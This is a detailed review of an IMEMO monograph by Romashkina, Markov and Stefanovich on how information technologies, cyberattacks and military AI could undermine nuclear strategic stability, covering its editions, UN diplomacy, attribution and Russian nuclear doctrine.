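# The IMEMO monograph "International Security, Strategic Stability and Information Technologies" by Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich

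## The book, its authors and its two editions

*International Security, Strategic Stability and Information Technologies* is a 98-page monograph in Russian by Natalia Romashkina, Alexey Markov and Dmitry Stefanovich. The Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, published it in 2020 and followed it in 2023 with an updated English version of 111 pages, *Information Technologies and International Security*. The English version argues that attacks on computers and communication links could start a war between states by mistake, in the worst case a nuclear one, and calls for states to agree on controls through the United Nations. It uses the term "information and communication technologies" (ICT), which is usual at the UN and in Russian diplomacy, while Western texts often use "cyber".

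IMEMO has a long record in arms control. It publishes a Russian edition of the SIPRI Yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual survey of armaments, and adds a volume of its own articles. The volume from the same year as the monograph, *Russia* (2020), includes work on the military use of artificial intelligence. The institute had already published three collections on information security: a Russian one on threats in the crises and conflicts of the 21st century (2015), an English one with a matching title (2016) and a Russian one on military and political relations (2016). Romashkina co-edited both 2016 collections with Andrei Zagorsky, and the introduction to the 2023 edition describes the book as a continuation of this series.

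IMEMO approved the English text, a free electronic publication, on 31 May 2023. It is intended for specialists, university lecturers and students, and "English speakers and English learners". The *Book Review* of PIR Center, a Russian institute that works on nuclear nonproliferation, also recommends it to newcomers to cybersecurity. The military scientist N.I. Turko and the computer security specialist S.A. Petrenko reviewed it before publication, and its bibliography includes works by both.

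### The three authors

Romashkina is a political scientist and heads the Information Security Problems Group at IMEMO's Center for International Security. The Russian International Affairs Council's profile page, *Natalia Romashkina*, also lists her as a corresponding member of the Academy of Military Science. She published a book on strategic stability in 2008 and later included computers in her work on the subject. Romashkina (2018), *Информационная безопасность как часть проблемы обеспечения стратегической стабильности* ("Information security as part of the problem of ensuring strategic stability"), named the systems that control nuclear weapons as the greatest worry. The 2023 edition includes a diagram of the weak points of nuclear arsenals from Romashkina (2019), *Global Military Political Problems in International Informational Security*.

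Markov is an engineer and a professor of information security at Bauman Moscow State Technical University. Six diagrams in his chapter on software draw on the experience of Echelon, a Russian company that tests software for security certificates. This matters because he argues in the chapter that testing laboratories should have access to program source code.

Stefanovich is a researcher at the same IMEMO center as Romashkina and writes mainly about nuclear weapons and related technology. By the end of 2020 he had published several short pieces on the overlap between nuclear and cyber risks, and a chapter on artificial intelligence in Russian strategic weapons. He took up the theme again in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025), published in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*.

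### The terms on which the argument depends

Strategic stability, in its traditional sense, is a state of relations between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. If each side expects to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to retaliate, striking first gains nothing. Stability weakens when one side doubts that its weapons would survive or that the order to use them would get through.

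Romashkina keeps this definition and adds a wider one from her earlier book. There, strategic stability is a state of peace, meaning the absence of large-scale war, which a military and political system maintains for a given period despite constant disturbances. She lists twelve disturbing factors, including American missile defense, the collapse of arms control treaties, the placing of nuclear and conventional weapons on the same launchers, and a fading fear of nuclear war among politicians and the public. Stability is harder to assess under the wider definition, because military analysts can at least try to calculate whether a country could retaliate after an attack, but a fading fear is very hard to measure. Romashkina calls for agreed criteria, above all quantitative ones, for judging how stable the system is, but the book contains no such scale.

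Nuclear command and control consists of the people, computers and communication links through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect an incoming missile attack. Sensors pick up a launch, computers combine and assess the signals, leaders decide, and the command links carry their order to the crews. A fault or deception at any step can distort everything after it. The English translation uses different abbreviations for the same system, which a reader may not realize. Command and control appears as ACCS in some places and AMBS in others, with NC3 as the Western equivalent. Early warning is usually EWS, but in Stefanovich's section on nuclear forces it sometimes becomes MWS, which is missing from the book's list of abbreviations.

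The political difficulty is that "security" means different things in Western and Russian usage. In the West, cybersecurity generally means protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion and damage. Russian diplomats speak of international information security, and Romashkina takes her definition of it from a Russian state policy document. It is a condition of the global information space in which nobody can infringe the rights of individuals, society and the state concerning information, or unlawfully damage a country's critical information infrastructure. Western governments would recognize the concern for infrastructure, but the rights of "society and the state" extend much further, to what people read, watch and say to one another.

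In the foreword to the 2023 edition, Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes that Russia, China and their partners see the main danger in the power of ICT to sway public opinion, form opposition movements and destabilize the political system. The United States and other Western countries stress freedom of information and prefer narrower rules on military and political uses.

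The dispute has had practical effects since the UN's first group of governmental experts on the subject, with members from 15 states, met in 2004 and 2005 and ended without a substantive report. Romashkina describes two disagreements. Russia, China, Brazil and others wanted the group to deal with the use of ICT for military and political ends, while the United States, Britain, Germany and France thought it should consider only crime and terrorism. Russia and its supporters also wanted the group to examine threats from the content of information, but the Americans would discuss only the technical security of infrastructure. Romashkina writes that states have still not compromised on either point, though she also reports that the American position on military uses softened after 2009.

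Markov goes further than his co-author, arguing that a precise definition of international information security is impossible because states interpret threats in the information sphere differently for political reasons. This is awkward for a book about how to achieve such security, since a treaty against "information weapons" would have to specify whether a broadcast or a social media campaign can be one. In his own chapter, Markov uses the narrower, technical definitions of international standards bodies. Romashkina notes a similar split inside Russia, where official policy documents avoid the word "cyber" but technical regulations use it freely. The Russian term "information security" is still current. *Формирование международного режима в области информационной безопасности* (Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov, 2025) examines how an international regime for it might take shape.

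### Four chapters, three hands

Each author signed separate parts of the 2023 edition, and those parts differ in how recent their material is.

| Part | Pages | Author | Latest dated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreword | 4–5 | Arbatov | War in Ukraine, 2022–2023 |
| 1. ICT and international security | 12–33 | Romashkina | US cybersecurity strategy, March 2023 |
| 2. Software systems | 34–55 | Markov | 2019 |
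| 3. Supercomputers | 56–64 | Stefanovich | September 2020 |
| 4.1. Strategic stability | 65–76 | Romashkina | 2022 |
| 4.2. Nuclear deterrence | 76–87 | Stefanovich | British government factsheet, February 2022 |
| 4.3. Attribution of attacks | 87–100 | Markov | November 2021 |

The first chapter is mostly diplomatic history. It begins in 1998, when Russia proposed that the Russian and American presidents sign a statement supporting a ban on developing, producing and using information weapons. The statement they signed that September covered only promoting the benefits of the information revolution and reducing its harms. Russia then submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in December without the references to information weapons, information warfare and a regime to prohibit them. Similar resolutions followed almost every year, usually without a vote.

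Romashkina lists the votes on the resolutions in a table. From 2005 to 2008 the United States cast the only vote against. In 2018, 119 states voted in favor and 45 against, with 14 abstaining. A year later only six voted against, but 45 abstained. She treats the persistence of the resolutions as a Russian achievement. The near-unanimity of the early years partly supports her, but it came after the provisions Russia wanted most had been removed. The rest of the chapter covers the UN expert groups, threats to military facilities and gaps in Russian law.

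Markov's second chapter is about defects and vulnerabilities in code. A defect is an error in the design or writing of a program. It becomes a vulnerability when someone can use it to harm the system, and the risk is usually the probability of that harm multiplied by its size. Markov holds that diplomats have concentrated on the later stages of a conflict, when attacks are under way or finished, and have neglected the stage when attackers look for weaknesses.

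To show why developers cannot simply test every weakness away, he takes a trivial program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 quintillion. At one second per check, Markov gives the time for a full test as 584.9 trillion years. The correct figure is 584.9 billion, but the slip does no damage to his point. Real programs are vastly more complicated, and someone who hides malicious code in one can set it to respond only to a rare combination of inputs. Markov concludes that testers who see only a program's behavior will miss such code, and that they need to read the source. (The translation calls these hidden insertions "bookmarks" or "tabs", a literal rendering of the Russian word, and turns "fuzzing", the practice of bombarding a program with random inputs, into "phasing".)

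He also maintains that well-managed software companies produce fewer vulnerabilities, and reports a strict inverse correlation. He supports this with a chart he made himself and a figure from Microsoft, which reported that vulnerabilities fell by more than 80 percent after it introduced a formal process for secure development. A company's report of its own success is weak evidence for a general law, though the direction of the effect is plausible.

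Stefanovich's short third chapter deals with supercomputers, in particular their role in maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions. All three authors contributed to the fourth chapter, which is the longest. Romashkina describes how ICT affects strategic stability in general, Stefanovich examines ways of interfering with nuclear forces, and Markov covers attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it.

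### What changed between 2020 and 2023

The English edition contains no list of changes, so a comparison based on its text has to rely on credits and dates. Three items are explicitly credited to the 2020 edition: a table of threats to military facilities, a table of states with ballistic missiles, and a map of American partners in missile defense. The table of threats is the most important, since it already includes the mistaken authorization of a missile launch, false warnings of an enemy attack, damage to communication channels and a loss of commanders' confidence in their own systems. The core of the argument was therefore in place by 2020. The table of missile states was compiled less carefully, with a single entry for Serbia and Montenegro, a union that dissolved in 2006.

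Some parts show little or no sign of revision. The supercomputer rankings date from June 2020, and the latest event in that chapter is an agreement from September of that year. The software chapter seems older. In it, Markov refers to an intrusion into American satellite systems "last year" and cites a news report from June 2018, so he probably wrote the passage in 2019. Neither chapter seems to have been written in 2023, though these dates don't prove that the same wording appeared in the Russian edition.

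Other material must be new. Arbatov's foreword mentions the threat of nuclear war in 2022–2023 in connection with Ukraine, and he doubts that states will agree on specific limits in the foreseeable future. Romashkina added accounts of the 2021 UN agreements and of that year's Russian-American talks and their breakdown. She writes that the United States unilaterally left the 2021 cyber agreements in 2022, using Russia's "special military operation" as a pretext. She cites no document for the withdrawal and uses the Russian government's phrasing. She also writes that the whole problem has moved to a "new format", an expression that recurs in the title of her article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, according to IMEMO's *Article by Natalia Romashkina in the Stimson Center Report*.

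The attribution section, in its present form, also postdates 2020. Markov evidently wrote it late in 2021, since he cites Russia's National Security Strategy of July 2021 and a Microsoft report from that October, and refers to a UN agreement reached "this year". The English edition's bibliography lists a 2022 journal article on attribution by Markov and Romashkina.

Old and new passages do not always fit together, so a claim may be older than the year on the cover suggests. Romashkina reports that the UN decided in October 2021 to merge its two parallel groups on information security, one initiated by Russia and the other by the United States, but on the next page she discusses the work that still lies ahead of "both groups". In the fourth chapter, Russia's missile forces "are expected to be fully digital by 2020", three years before the English edition appeared. Stefanovich quotes the 2018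 US Nuclear Posture Review, although the United States had issued a new one in October 2022.

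## How cyberattacks could weaken nuclear deterrence

Deterrence depends on the expectation that a country under nuclear attack can still retaliate and that a country nobody has attacked will not launch. In the fourth chapter of the 2023 edition, Romashkina and colleagues argue that information and communication technologies can undermine both expectations. Romashkina wants criteria for strategic stability, a term she uses in the wider sense of a peace that survives disturbances. Russia and the United States once discussed criteria of this kind, but she writes that the talks stopped in the mid-1990s because Washington saw no need for them.

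An estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war would help, because a long peace is weak evidence of a stable one. Suppose the chance were 1 percent a year. The probability of thirty peaceful years would then be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 97 percent. Thirty years of peace would hardly show which of the two risks people had been living with, though one is ten times the other. Without such an estimate, Romashkina's claim that stability is lower now than in the Cold War rests on a list of things that have got worse.

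### Twelve sources of disturbance

The twelve items on her list fall into four groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Powers and treaties | A changed world order in which China takes no part in nuclear disarmament; the erosion of arms control after American withdrawals from two treaties; a growing number of states with missiles and nuclear weapons |
| Doctrines and attitudes | Nuclear doctrines that lower the threshold for use; NATO's decision that a cyberattack can trigger collective defense; a fading fear of nuclear war |
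| Weapons | American missile defense; precise non-nuclear weapons; nuclear and conventional weapons on the same platforms; low-yield nuclear weapons |
| Space | Anti-satellite tools that use ICT; the possible militarization of outer space |

Only two of the twelve factors, NATO's policy and the anti-satellite tools, have much to do with computers in themselves, but Romashkina argues that hostile use of ICT makes all twelve worse. In a 2019 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Romashkina went further, writing that all the destabilizing factors "are due to the development of ICTs", which is hard to believe of China's rise or the end of a missile treaty. In the 2023 version, which is easier to defend, cyber threats aggravate and complicate existing problems, so states do not need new principles of deterrence. For instance, an opponent already has to guess whether a dual-capable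 missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a corrupted sensor reading makes that guess less reliable. In a paper on cyber operations and nuclear weapons, the Nautilus Institute similarly argues that the risks of nuclear command date from the Cold War and that modern computing compounds them by making the systems more complex.

The list has a political slant, as it includes several American and NATO policies but no Russian action. On China it is still largely up to date. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three leaders reaffirmed in November 2026 that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The leaders set no time frame and made no arms-control commitments.

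Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Romashkina writes that in 2018 the security company Symantec found hidden code that allowed intruders to change the orbit of an American military satellite. *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), by Karasev, who also works at IMEMO, describes what seems to be the same case more cautiously. It says only that the attackers went after systems that control satellites, which suggests they may have wanted to disrupt a spacecraft as well as spy.

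### Three problems for nuclear powers

Romashkina describes three problems involving nuclear weapons. One is the growing chance that an opponent could use ICT to disable them. Her 2019 article mentions rising interest in "left of launch" methods, which stop a missile before it leaves the ground. A government that doubts its missiles will work might decide they are no longer worth keeping and agree to cuts. She thinks it more likely that governments would build more sophisticated and better protected weapons, leading to an arms race.

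Romashkina considers a launch on false information the most serious threat, "though still unlikely". In this scenario, the leadership gives a valid order and the crews obey it, but the reason for the order is false. She sees three ways this could happen: false reports of incoming missiles from the early warning system, interference with communications at the command posts of the missile forces, and intrusion into the command system itself. Attacks during a crisis could also cut short the search for alternatives to force and tempt one side to try to win without suffering retaliation. She says that both countries have had technical failures and human errors that could have led to a launch, but she names none. In 2019 she had called the influence of ICT on nuclear decisions the most serious threat "not in theory but in fact", but she gives no probability in either text.

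As a partial remedy, she proposes quantum cryptography, which reveals eavesdropping because intercepting a message disturbs the particles that carry it. This could protect the link between a command post and a missile unit, but it would not help if an attack made a radar produce false readings, because the link would still transmit them securely.

The remaining problem is whether nuclear weapons should deter information attacks on military sites and other critical infrastructure. Romashkina calls this problem "purely theoretical" so far, but expects it to become more acute as the nuclear and information spheres intertwine. Later in the monograph, Stefanovich describes an existing Russian policy that addresses part of this problem.

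### Attacks, attackers and targets

Stefanovich distinguishes five types of attack by the means used:

1. malicious software that enters through outside networks;
2. malicious software on physical media, such as a portable drive;
3. electronic warfare, which jams or distorts radio signals;
4. hidden flaws in hardware or software that date from its manufacture or delivery;
5. false-data attacks, which deceive the sensors and analysis systems that commanders rely on.

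He thinks network intrusion is hardly possible against individual missile units unless somebody breaks the rules and connects their computers to an outside network. Infected storage media are a real threat to all nuclear forces, though less so to submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers on patrol. Forces on patrol are more exposed to electronic warfare because they have left the layered defenses of their bases. Hidden flaws are more likely in mass-produced equipment, whose design an opponent can study more easily.

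Stefanovich suggests that the old-fashioned storage media still used in nuclear forces may be among the best protections against cyberattacks. Karasev agrees that old, isolated, custom-built systems are harder to attack, but warns that this advantage is disappearing. Repairs and upgrades can introduce new weaknesses, and malware infected Iran's nuclear program even though its facilities were isolated.

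The possible attackers are states, groups that act for them, private organizations (terrorist or commercial) and individuals. Stefanovich regards states as the most capable and, where they have nuclear weapons, also the most vulnerable. A company might sell its services to a nuclear power, a terrorist group might try to blackmail one, and an individual might act for money, ideology or emotion. Karasev worries more about small players. He argues that cyber weapons are cheap enough for a small country to become a great cyber power, which would bring actors outside every arms control agreement into the nuclear balance. But he also reports an estimate that Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, cost $100 million to develop, and says that an attack comparable to weapons of mass destruction would take specialists and long preparation. Both points suggest that the gravest attacks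 would come mainly from states.

Stefanovich expects the most catastrophic results from interference with command and warning systems. A fault in one launcher disables only that launcher, but all the warning sensors inform the same few leaders, whose orders go out to the whole force. A single deception near the top could therefore affect every weapon. The book concludes that nobody can identify which elements of nuclear forces are most susceptible to attack. This is compatible with Stefanovich's judgment, which concerns the damage an attack would do rather than its chance of success.

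### When spying looks like preparation for war

The chapter's most original argument is that when a government discovers an intrusion into a network, it cannot tell whether the intruder means to spy or to do damage. Stefanovich compares a cyber weapon to a missile because in both, the means of delivery is separate from the payload. An intruder who enters a network to gather information can later use the same access to install something destructive.

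Suppose state A has put spying software into a network that state B uses to control its nuclear weapons, and has no plan to do more. If relations then deteriorate, A has an incentive to replace the spying program with a destructive one, and B knows it. B's technicians find the original program, but they cannot tell from the code what A intends. B may lose the ability to retaliate if it waits, so it has a reason to act first, and Stefanovich warns that its action may extend beyond cyberspace. A war could start because B was trying to protect its deterrent, even though A wanted only information.

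Each step is plausible, but the last one needs more support than he gives it. B could clean the network, switch to a backup, send its submarines to sea or confront A privately. A strike makes sense only if B believes that these measures would fail, that its deterrent depends on the network, and that striking would leave it better off than waiting. B must also be sure that the software belongs to A. The closest real event in the book is Israel's use of force in 2019 in response to computer attacks from the Gaza Strip, but Israel's opponent had no nuclear weapons.

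Experimental evidence also counts against a rapid move to war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players that tested whether uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emption or restraint, and whether certainty encourages aggressive campaigns against the other side's forces. Fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to pre-empt. Players do not face the pressures of a real crisis, and the result does not exclude slower routes to war. But the sample is large for this kind of research, and Stefanovich offers no comparable evidence for his last step.

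### High alert and delegated authority

Governments that fear a cyberattack can change how fast they can launch or who may give the order, but both changes have drawbacks. Forces on high alert can retaliate before incoming missiles destroy them, which discourages a first strike, but their leaders have very little time to discover that a warning is false. Stefanovich says that keeping intercontinental missiles at high readiness remains the best solution for Russia and the United States, because their leaders value guaranteed retaliation more than they fear an accidental launch. He also says that high readiness worsens the vulnerability of command systems. He does not explain why leaders' priorities should stay the same once false alarms become easier to produce.

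If a cyberattack could cut a country's leadership off from its nuclear forces, the government might delegate the authority to launch to lower commanders. Stefanovich thinks this might appeal especially to the smaller nuclear powers, for which losing their weapons would be gravest. But a commander acting on a false alarm or a poor understanding of events could then start a nuclear war.

He says that the threat grows in proportion to the number of authorized commanders. This is roughly right if each has the same small chance *q* of making a fatal mistake and they err independently. With *n* commanders, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to *nq* when *nq* is small. If all of them see the same false warning, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the total risk still grows with *n* but more slowly. A cyberattack might also raise *q*.

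### Attribution

State B in the spying example must know who planted the software before it can respond. Markov divides attribution into a technical part, which identifies the source of an attack, and a legal part, which assigns responsibility. He rates the technical part as highly reliable and the legal part as unreliable. Investigators may trace an attack to a computer or a known group and still be unable to show that a government ordered it. (The table in which he compares the two seems to have a pair of entries swapped. It matches the technical part with a "political certificate" and the legal part with a "technical report".)

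The most elaborate method Markov describes for tracing an attack has six lines of inquiry: the malicious software, the infrastructure behind the attack, the control servers, traces left by the developers' debugging, secret or open intelligence, and who benefits. Separate teams can pursue them at the same time. Attackers can mislead all the teams with a "false flag", evidence that points to somebody else. Markov notes that this often backfires because attackers do not control every trace they leave, but in a nuclear crisis investigators may not have time to find the mistake. Karasev points out that existing methods cannot establish the source of an attack both quickly and accurately, which matters most for a country that plans to launch on warning.

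Markov also objects to the politics of attribution. He states that American organizations publish 90 percent of attribution reports and that these mostly accuse Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. He does not say how many reports he counted or how he chose them, and even if the figure is right, it does not show whether the accusations are true. He argues more convincingly that countries with better access to networks and data can investigate more, so other countries must either trust their findings or reject them. But he overstates the bias when he claims that MITRE, an American non-profit organization, leaves out hacker groups funded by the United States, its allies and partners. His own table lists the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, among the countries MITRE accuses, and Turkey, a NATO member, among those Microsoft accuses.

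As an example of a groundless claim, Markov says that accusations of Russian cyberattacks affecting American elections were followed by an official admission of a lack of evidence. He cites the US *Joint Statement from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security* on the 2020 elections, in which the departments reported no evidence that any foreign government had manipulated the results. They also reported that actors linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments had "materially impacted the security of certain networks". The departments' *Key Findings and Recommendations from the Joint Report* (2021) states that Russian and Iranian campaigns compromised several networks that managed some election functions, but did not affect votes or voter data.

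Markov treats a finding that nobody changed the votes as proof that there was no evidence of hacking. The departments also did not examine attempts to sway voters, so their statement cannot settle that accusation. A stronger objection would be that the full report is classified, so foreign readers have to take its conclusions about the intruders on trust. Karasev makes this objection without denying the intrusions. In his view, public accusations without an international procedure for examining the evidence raise tensions that third parties can exploit.

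### Russia's nuclear deterrence principles

In June 2020 President Putin approved the first principles on nuclear deterrence that Russia had made public. Paragraph 19 lists the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Stefanovich quotes the official English translation of item 19c, which covers an "attack by an adversary against critical governmental or military sites" whose disruption would undermine the nuclear forces' response. He takes this to mean interference of any kind and reports a wide consensus among Russian experts that it includes cyberattacks, though he cites none of them.

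The Russian text of the 2020 decree supports Stefanovich because it uses the noun *vozdeystviye*, an action or influence on something, which is broader than "attack". Read literally, paragraph 19 requires only that the adversary act on a site whose loss would disrupt retaliation, and does not clearly require that the site be put out of action. Spying software in an early warning computer might therefore qualify, which would make the ambiguity in Stefanovich's example part of official policy. But meeting the condition only makes nuclear use possible, and the president decides whether to order it. Neither the decree's conditions for nuclear use nor its list of military dangers explicitly mentions computer attacks.

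Putin approved a new version in November 2024. The Russian wording of 19c is unchanged, as the bilingual text in the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024) shows, but the official English translation is different. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the condition is now "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure". This is closer to the Russian than the earlier official translation, but a reader who compared only the two translations might conclude that Russia had lowered its threshold for cyberattacks in 2024. The institute's American translators chose "strike", which is narrower.

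Other parts of the policy did change. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the state's existence was at stake. In 2024 the condition became a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. On 29 November 2026 the newspaper Kommersant still described the decree in terms of a critical threat to sovereignty.

Two further changes are directly relevant to the chapter's argument. The 2020 version already allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against it or its allies. Item 19e now adds reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other air and space weapons that cross the Russian border. Both conditions depend on Russia's sensors, and a false-data attack could make either appear to be met. The new version also includes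 the principle of centralized command over the use of nuclear weapons, which is the opposite of delegation.

One of Romashkina's twelve factors is doctrine that claims to strengthen deterrence but lowers the threshold for nuclear use, and paragraph 19c of Russia's nuclear doctrine fits that description. Stefanovich notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review also counted attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". France keeps its "vital interests" deliberately vague, while China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. He finds no sign that Britain would use its nuclear weapons to deter cyberattacks.

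### Does fear of attack make nuclear forces safer?

Stefanovich says twice that governments that fear a cyberattack have a reason to guard against one, and adds that better protection of nuclear networks generally helps stability. This counteracts the other effects described in the chapter, but the monograph does not try to establish whether it outweighs them. It does not record successful and failed intrusions into nuclear systems, or compare risks before and after an improvement in security.

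Romashkina expects better protected nuclear weapons to feed an arms race and lower stability, while Stefanovich expects better protected networks to raise it. Both could be right, since a new missile threatens other countries in a way that a secure network does not. But modernization programs usually deliver new missiles and more secure networks together.

Karasev reports one piece of evidence that fear alone has not been enough. In 2018, American government auditors found critical cyber vulnerabilities in almost every major weapons program that underwent operational tests between 2012 and 2017. Officials told the *New York Times* that these programs included a new class of nuclear-armed submarine and a new land-based nuclear missile. But the testers found the flaws while both weapons were still in development, when engineers could most easily fix them.

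Karasev also argues that the effect of a new technology depends on whether a country plans to strike first, launch on warning or retaliate only after an attack. For a country that launches on warning, as he says Russia does, better analysis of sensor data could prevent a mistaken launch, and corrupted data could cause one. A country that retaliates only after an attack can wait out a false alarm, but it needs weapons and command links that would still work after a real attack. The same investment in security could therefore matter much more in one country than in another. He concludes that any assessment of the new technologies' impact "can only be hypothetical", because nobody has yet accumulated experience with them in nuclear command.

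## What the book says about artificial intelligence and supercomputers

Stefanovich devotes only about three pages of the 2023 edition to artificial intelligence (AI), in a subsection of the fourth chapter. It comes directly after the account of attacks on nuclear forces, and he begins by saying that AI amplifies all of those threats. Elsewhere Romashkina and colleagues mention AI mostly in passing. Their table of threats to military facilities lists military AI among the warning signs, and their conclusion lists "artificial intelligence", in quotation marks, among the factors that make nuclear forces vulnerable. The AI subsection cites no source dated after October 2019, so it describes the field before large language models came into wide use.

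The book takes its definition of AI from the national strategy that President Putin approved that month. The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Their results on specific tasks must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The phrase "specific tasks" fits nearly everything Stefanovich goes on to discuss, since each AI system does one job inside a larger weapon or command network.

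### From early warning to underwater drones

Stefanovich regards early warning as a critical area for machine analysis. Software would assess the scale of an attack, its source and the attacker's probable intentions, predict the damage and help prepare a suitable response. It would then help commanders move forces out of the way of incoming weapons and plan retaliation. Merging data from many sources in real time would give them a better picture of events. He adds that this is also why cyber weapons are such a threat to early warning, and that AI multiplies the risks, but he does not explain how.

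Merging data from several sensors can protect a warning system against a deceived sensor, but it can also create a new target. Suppose a system has three independent kinds of sensor, and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each. If the software reports an attack only when all three agree, the chance of a false report is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But an attacker who corrupts the software that merges the data needs to succeed only once.

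Stefanovich also worries that the officers who read the results may decide "under the powerful influence of 'machine' data", even if people still take part in assessing the situation, making the decision and using the weapons. He calls the extreme case an absolute substitution of human analysis. If an attacker then corrupts the input data or the software that prepares the decision, nobody is likely to correct the error.

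In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles the system indicated. An officer who merely passes on a machine's proposal cannot make that kind of correction. Stefanovich gives no example or experiment showing how often officers would defer to a machine.

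The book predicts that AI will help missiles and warheads mainly with targeting. Image analysis could identify a target, refine its location and find its weak points, so planners would need fewer warheads. Hypersonic gliders need onboard guidance because the plasma that forms around them at high speed makes them difficult to control from outside. Smart decoys and random course changes could help missiles get past defenses.

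He predicts an endless race between attack and defense, in which defenders would learn to deceive smart warheads. He cites a precedent from the late 1940s, when engineers built ground transmitters to confuse a nuclear bomb's radar altimeter so that the bomb would go off at the wrong time or fail. He says little about how better targeting would affect strategic stability. If fewer warheads can destroy each target, governments could reduce their arsenals, but a disarming strike would also become easier.

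Autonomy matters most under water, where radio contact is poor. Stefanovich's example is Russia's "ocean multipurpose system", the program that includes Poseidon, an underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear warhead. He cites a report that the warhead could have a yield of up to two megatons. A cyberattack could cause a catastrophic loss of control over such a vehicle. But a submerged vehicle would be hard to reach, so an attacker seems more likely to plant a flaw before departure.

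Autonomous machines belonging to rival states might also meet by chance. Stefanovich says it is difficult to predict how these "nuclear robots" would behave, and that an aggressive encounter could include attempted cyberattacks. This is the closest he comes to describing a danger caused by the machines' own behavior rather than by a human attacker.

### Automated retaliation and false data

Stefanovich considers a fully automated nuclear retaliatory strike technologically feasible. He thinks that if strategic stability deteriorated quickly, a government might well give autonomous systems advance authority to launch, for reasons similar to those for delegating authority to lower commanders. In that case, he says, the full range of threats from ICT would create "completely apocalyptic risks". He does not mention Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet retaliation system, which kept human officers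 in the launch process and did not need machine learning.

For both automated retaliation and autonomous nuclear weapons, he names false-data attacks, the last of his five types, as the key threat. He explains only that false information makes the analytical systems work incorrectly. His reasoning is presumably that an automated system launches when its data meet certain conditions, so an attacker who can make the data meet them does not have to break into the launch system or forge an order. Every component may work as designed, and no officer checks before the launch whether an attack makes sense in the political circumstances.

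Stefanovich also describes an attack on logistics software in which misleading information puts weapons and equipment out of action. A government that automates its forces to guarantee retaliation could therefore lose the ability to retaliate.

Testing would give only limited protection. Markov points out that hidden code can stay inactive until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. Software without hidden code can also fail on rare inputs, and an attacker can search for them, though neither author makes this connection. Stefanovich offers no evidence that any government plans to remove people from the decision altogether, so his scenario is a warning about a choice governments might make.

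### Diplomacy and omissions

Romashkina proposes one constructive use of AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research runs an online portal where states can voluntarily submit their views on how international law applies to ICT. The submissions are long, unstructured texts, and she suggests using machine learning to sort them by theme, extract concepts and count how often words occur. Analysts could then see where states agree and where new rules are needed. She calls this the best evidence of support for the peaceful use of ICT at the UN.

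She doubts that anyone can keep politics out of the data entirely, and notes that official submissions may leave out states' real concerns. She would therefore compare the submissions with discussions at conferences and institutions. Software can detect when two governments use the same phrase, but they may mean different things by it, as in the long dispute over "information security".

The monograph does not cover AI systems that pursue their own aims. In almost all of Stefanovich's scenarios, the machine is a tool that an enemy deceives or seizes. The book also leaves out general-purpose models, which can write, program and plan across many subjects, although the English edition appeared in 2023.

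The book also omits AI that finds flaws in software, a field that has advanced rapidly since 2025. Markov mentions related work in a table of research by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The table includes a project to automate the detection of hidden functions in mobile software, and the Cyber Grand Challenge, which he describes as a set of academic competitions. In the final of that contest, in 2016, machines competed to find and repair flaws without human help. Markov nevertheless concludes that how well security checks work depends largely on the skill of human experts.

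### Supercomputers and the temptation to strike first

Stefanovich's chapter on supercomputers introduces the term "supercomputer security", by which he means using supercomputers for national defense in the broadest sense, not protecting them from hackers. A country is secure in this respect if its vital interests are safe from a decisive advantage that other states or non-state actors might gain in supercomputing. The main uses are maintaining and modernizing nuclear weapons, developing other weapons with fewer trials, and forecasting weather for military operations.

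The unsigned introduction to the 2023 edition says that a country that falls behind might start a conflict before its position worsens. It also says that a country that is ahead, and knows its opponent lacks the same capability, might strike to make its dominance permanent. Both are versions of an old argument about preventive war, in which a government fights now because it expects worse odds later or fears losing its advantage.

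A lag in computing is a weak reason to take such a risk. Faster machines improve a country's weapons only after years of design and production, and in the meantime its opponent can still retaliate with existing warheads. Stefanovich's own examples suggest useful military work does not require a record-breaking machine. A Russian defense institute uses a computer with a peak speed of 1.2 teraflops, or 1.2 trillion operations a second, to model how blast waves affect mobile missile launchers and how radiation affects warhead instruments. Fugaku, the Japanese machine that was the world's fastest in June 2020, reached 415.5 petaflops, about 350,000 times as much.

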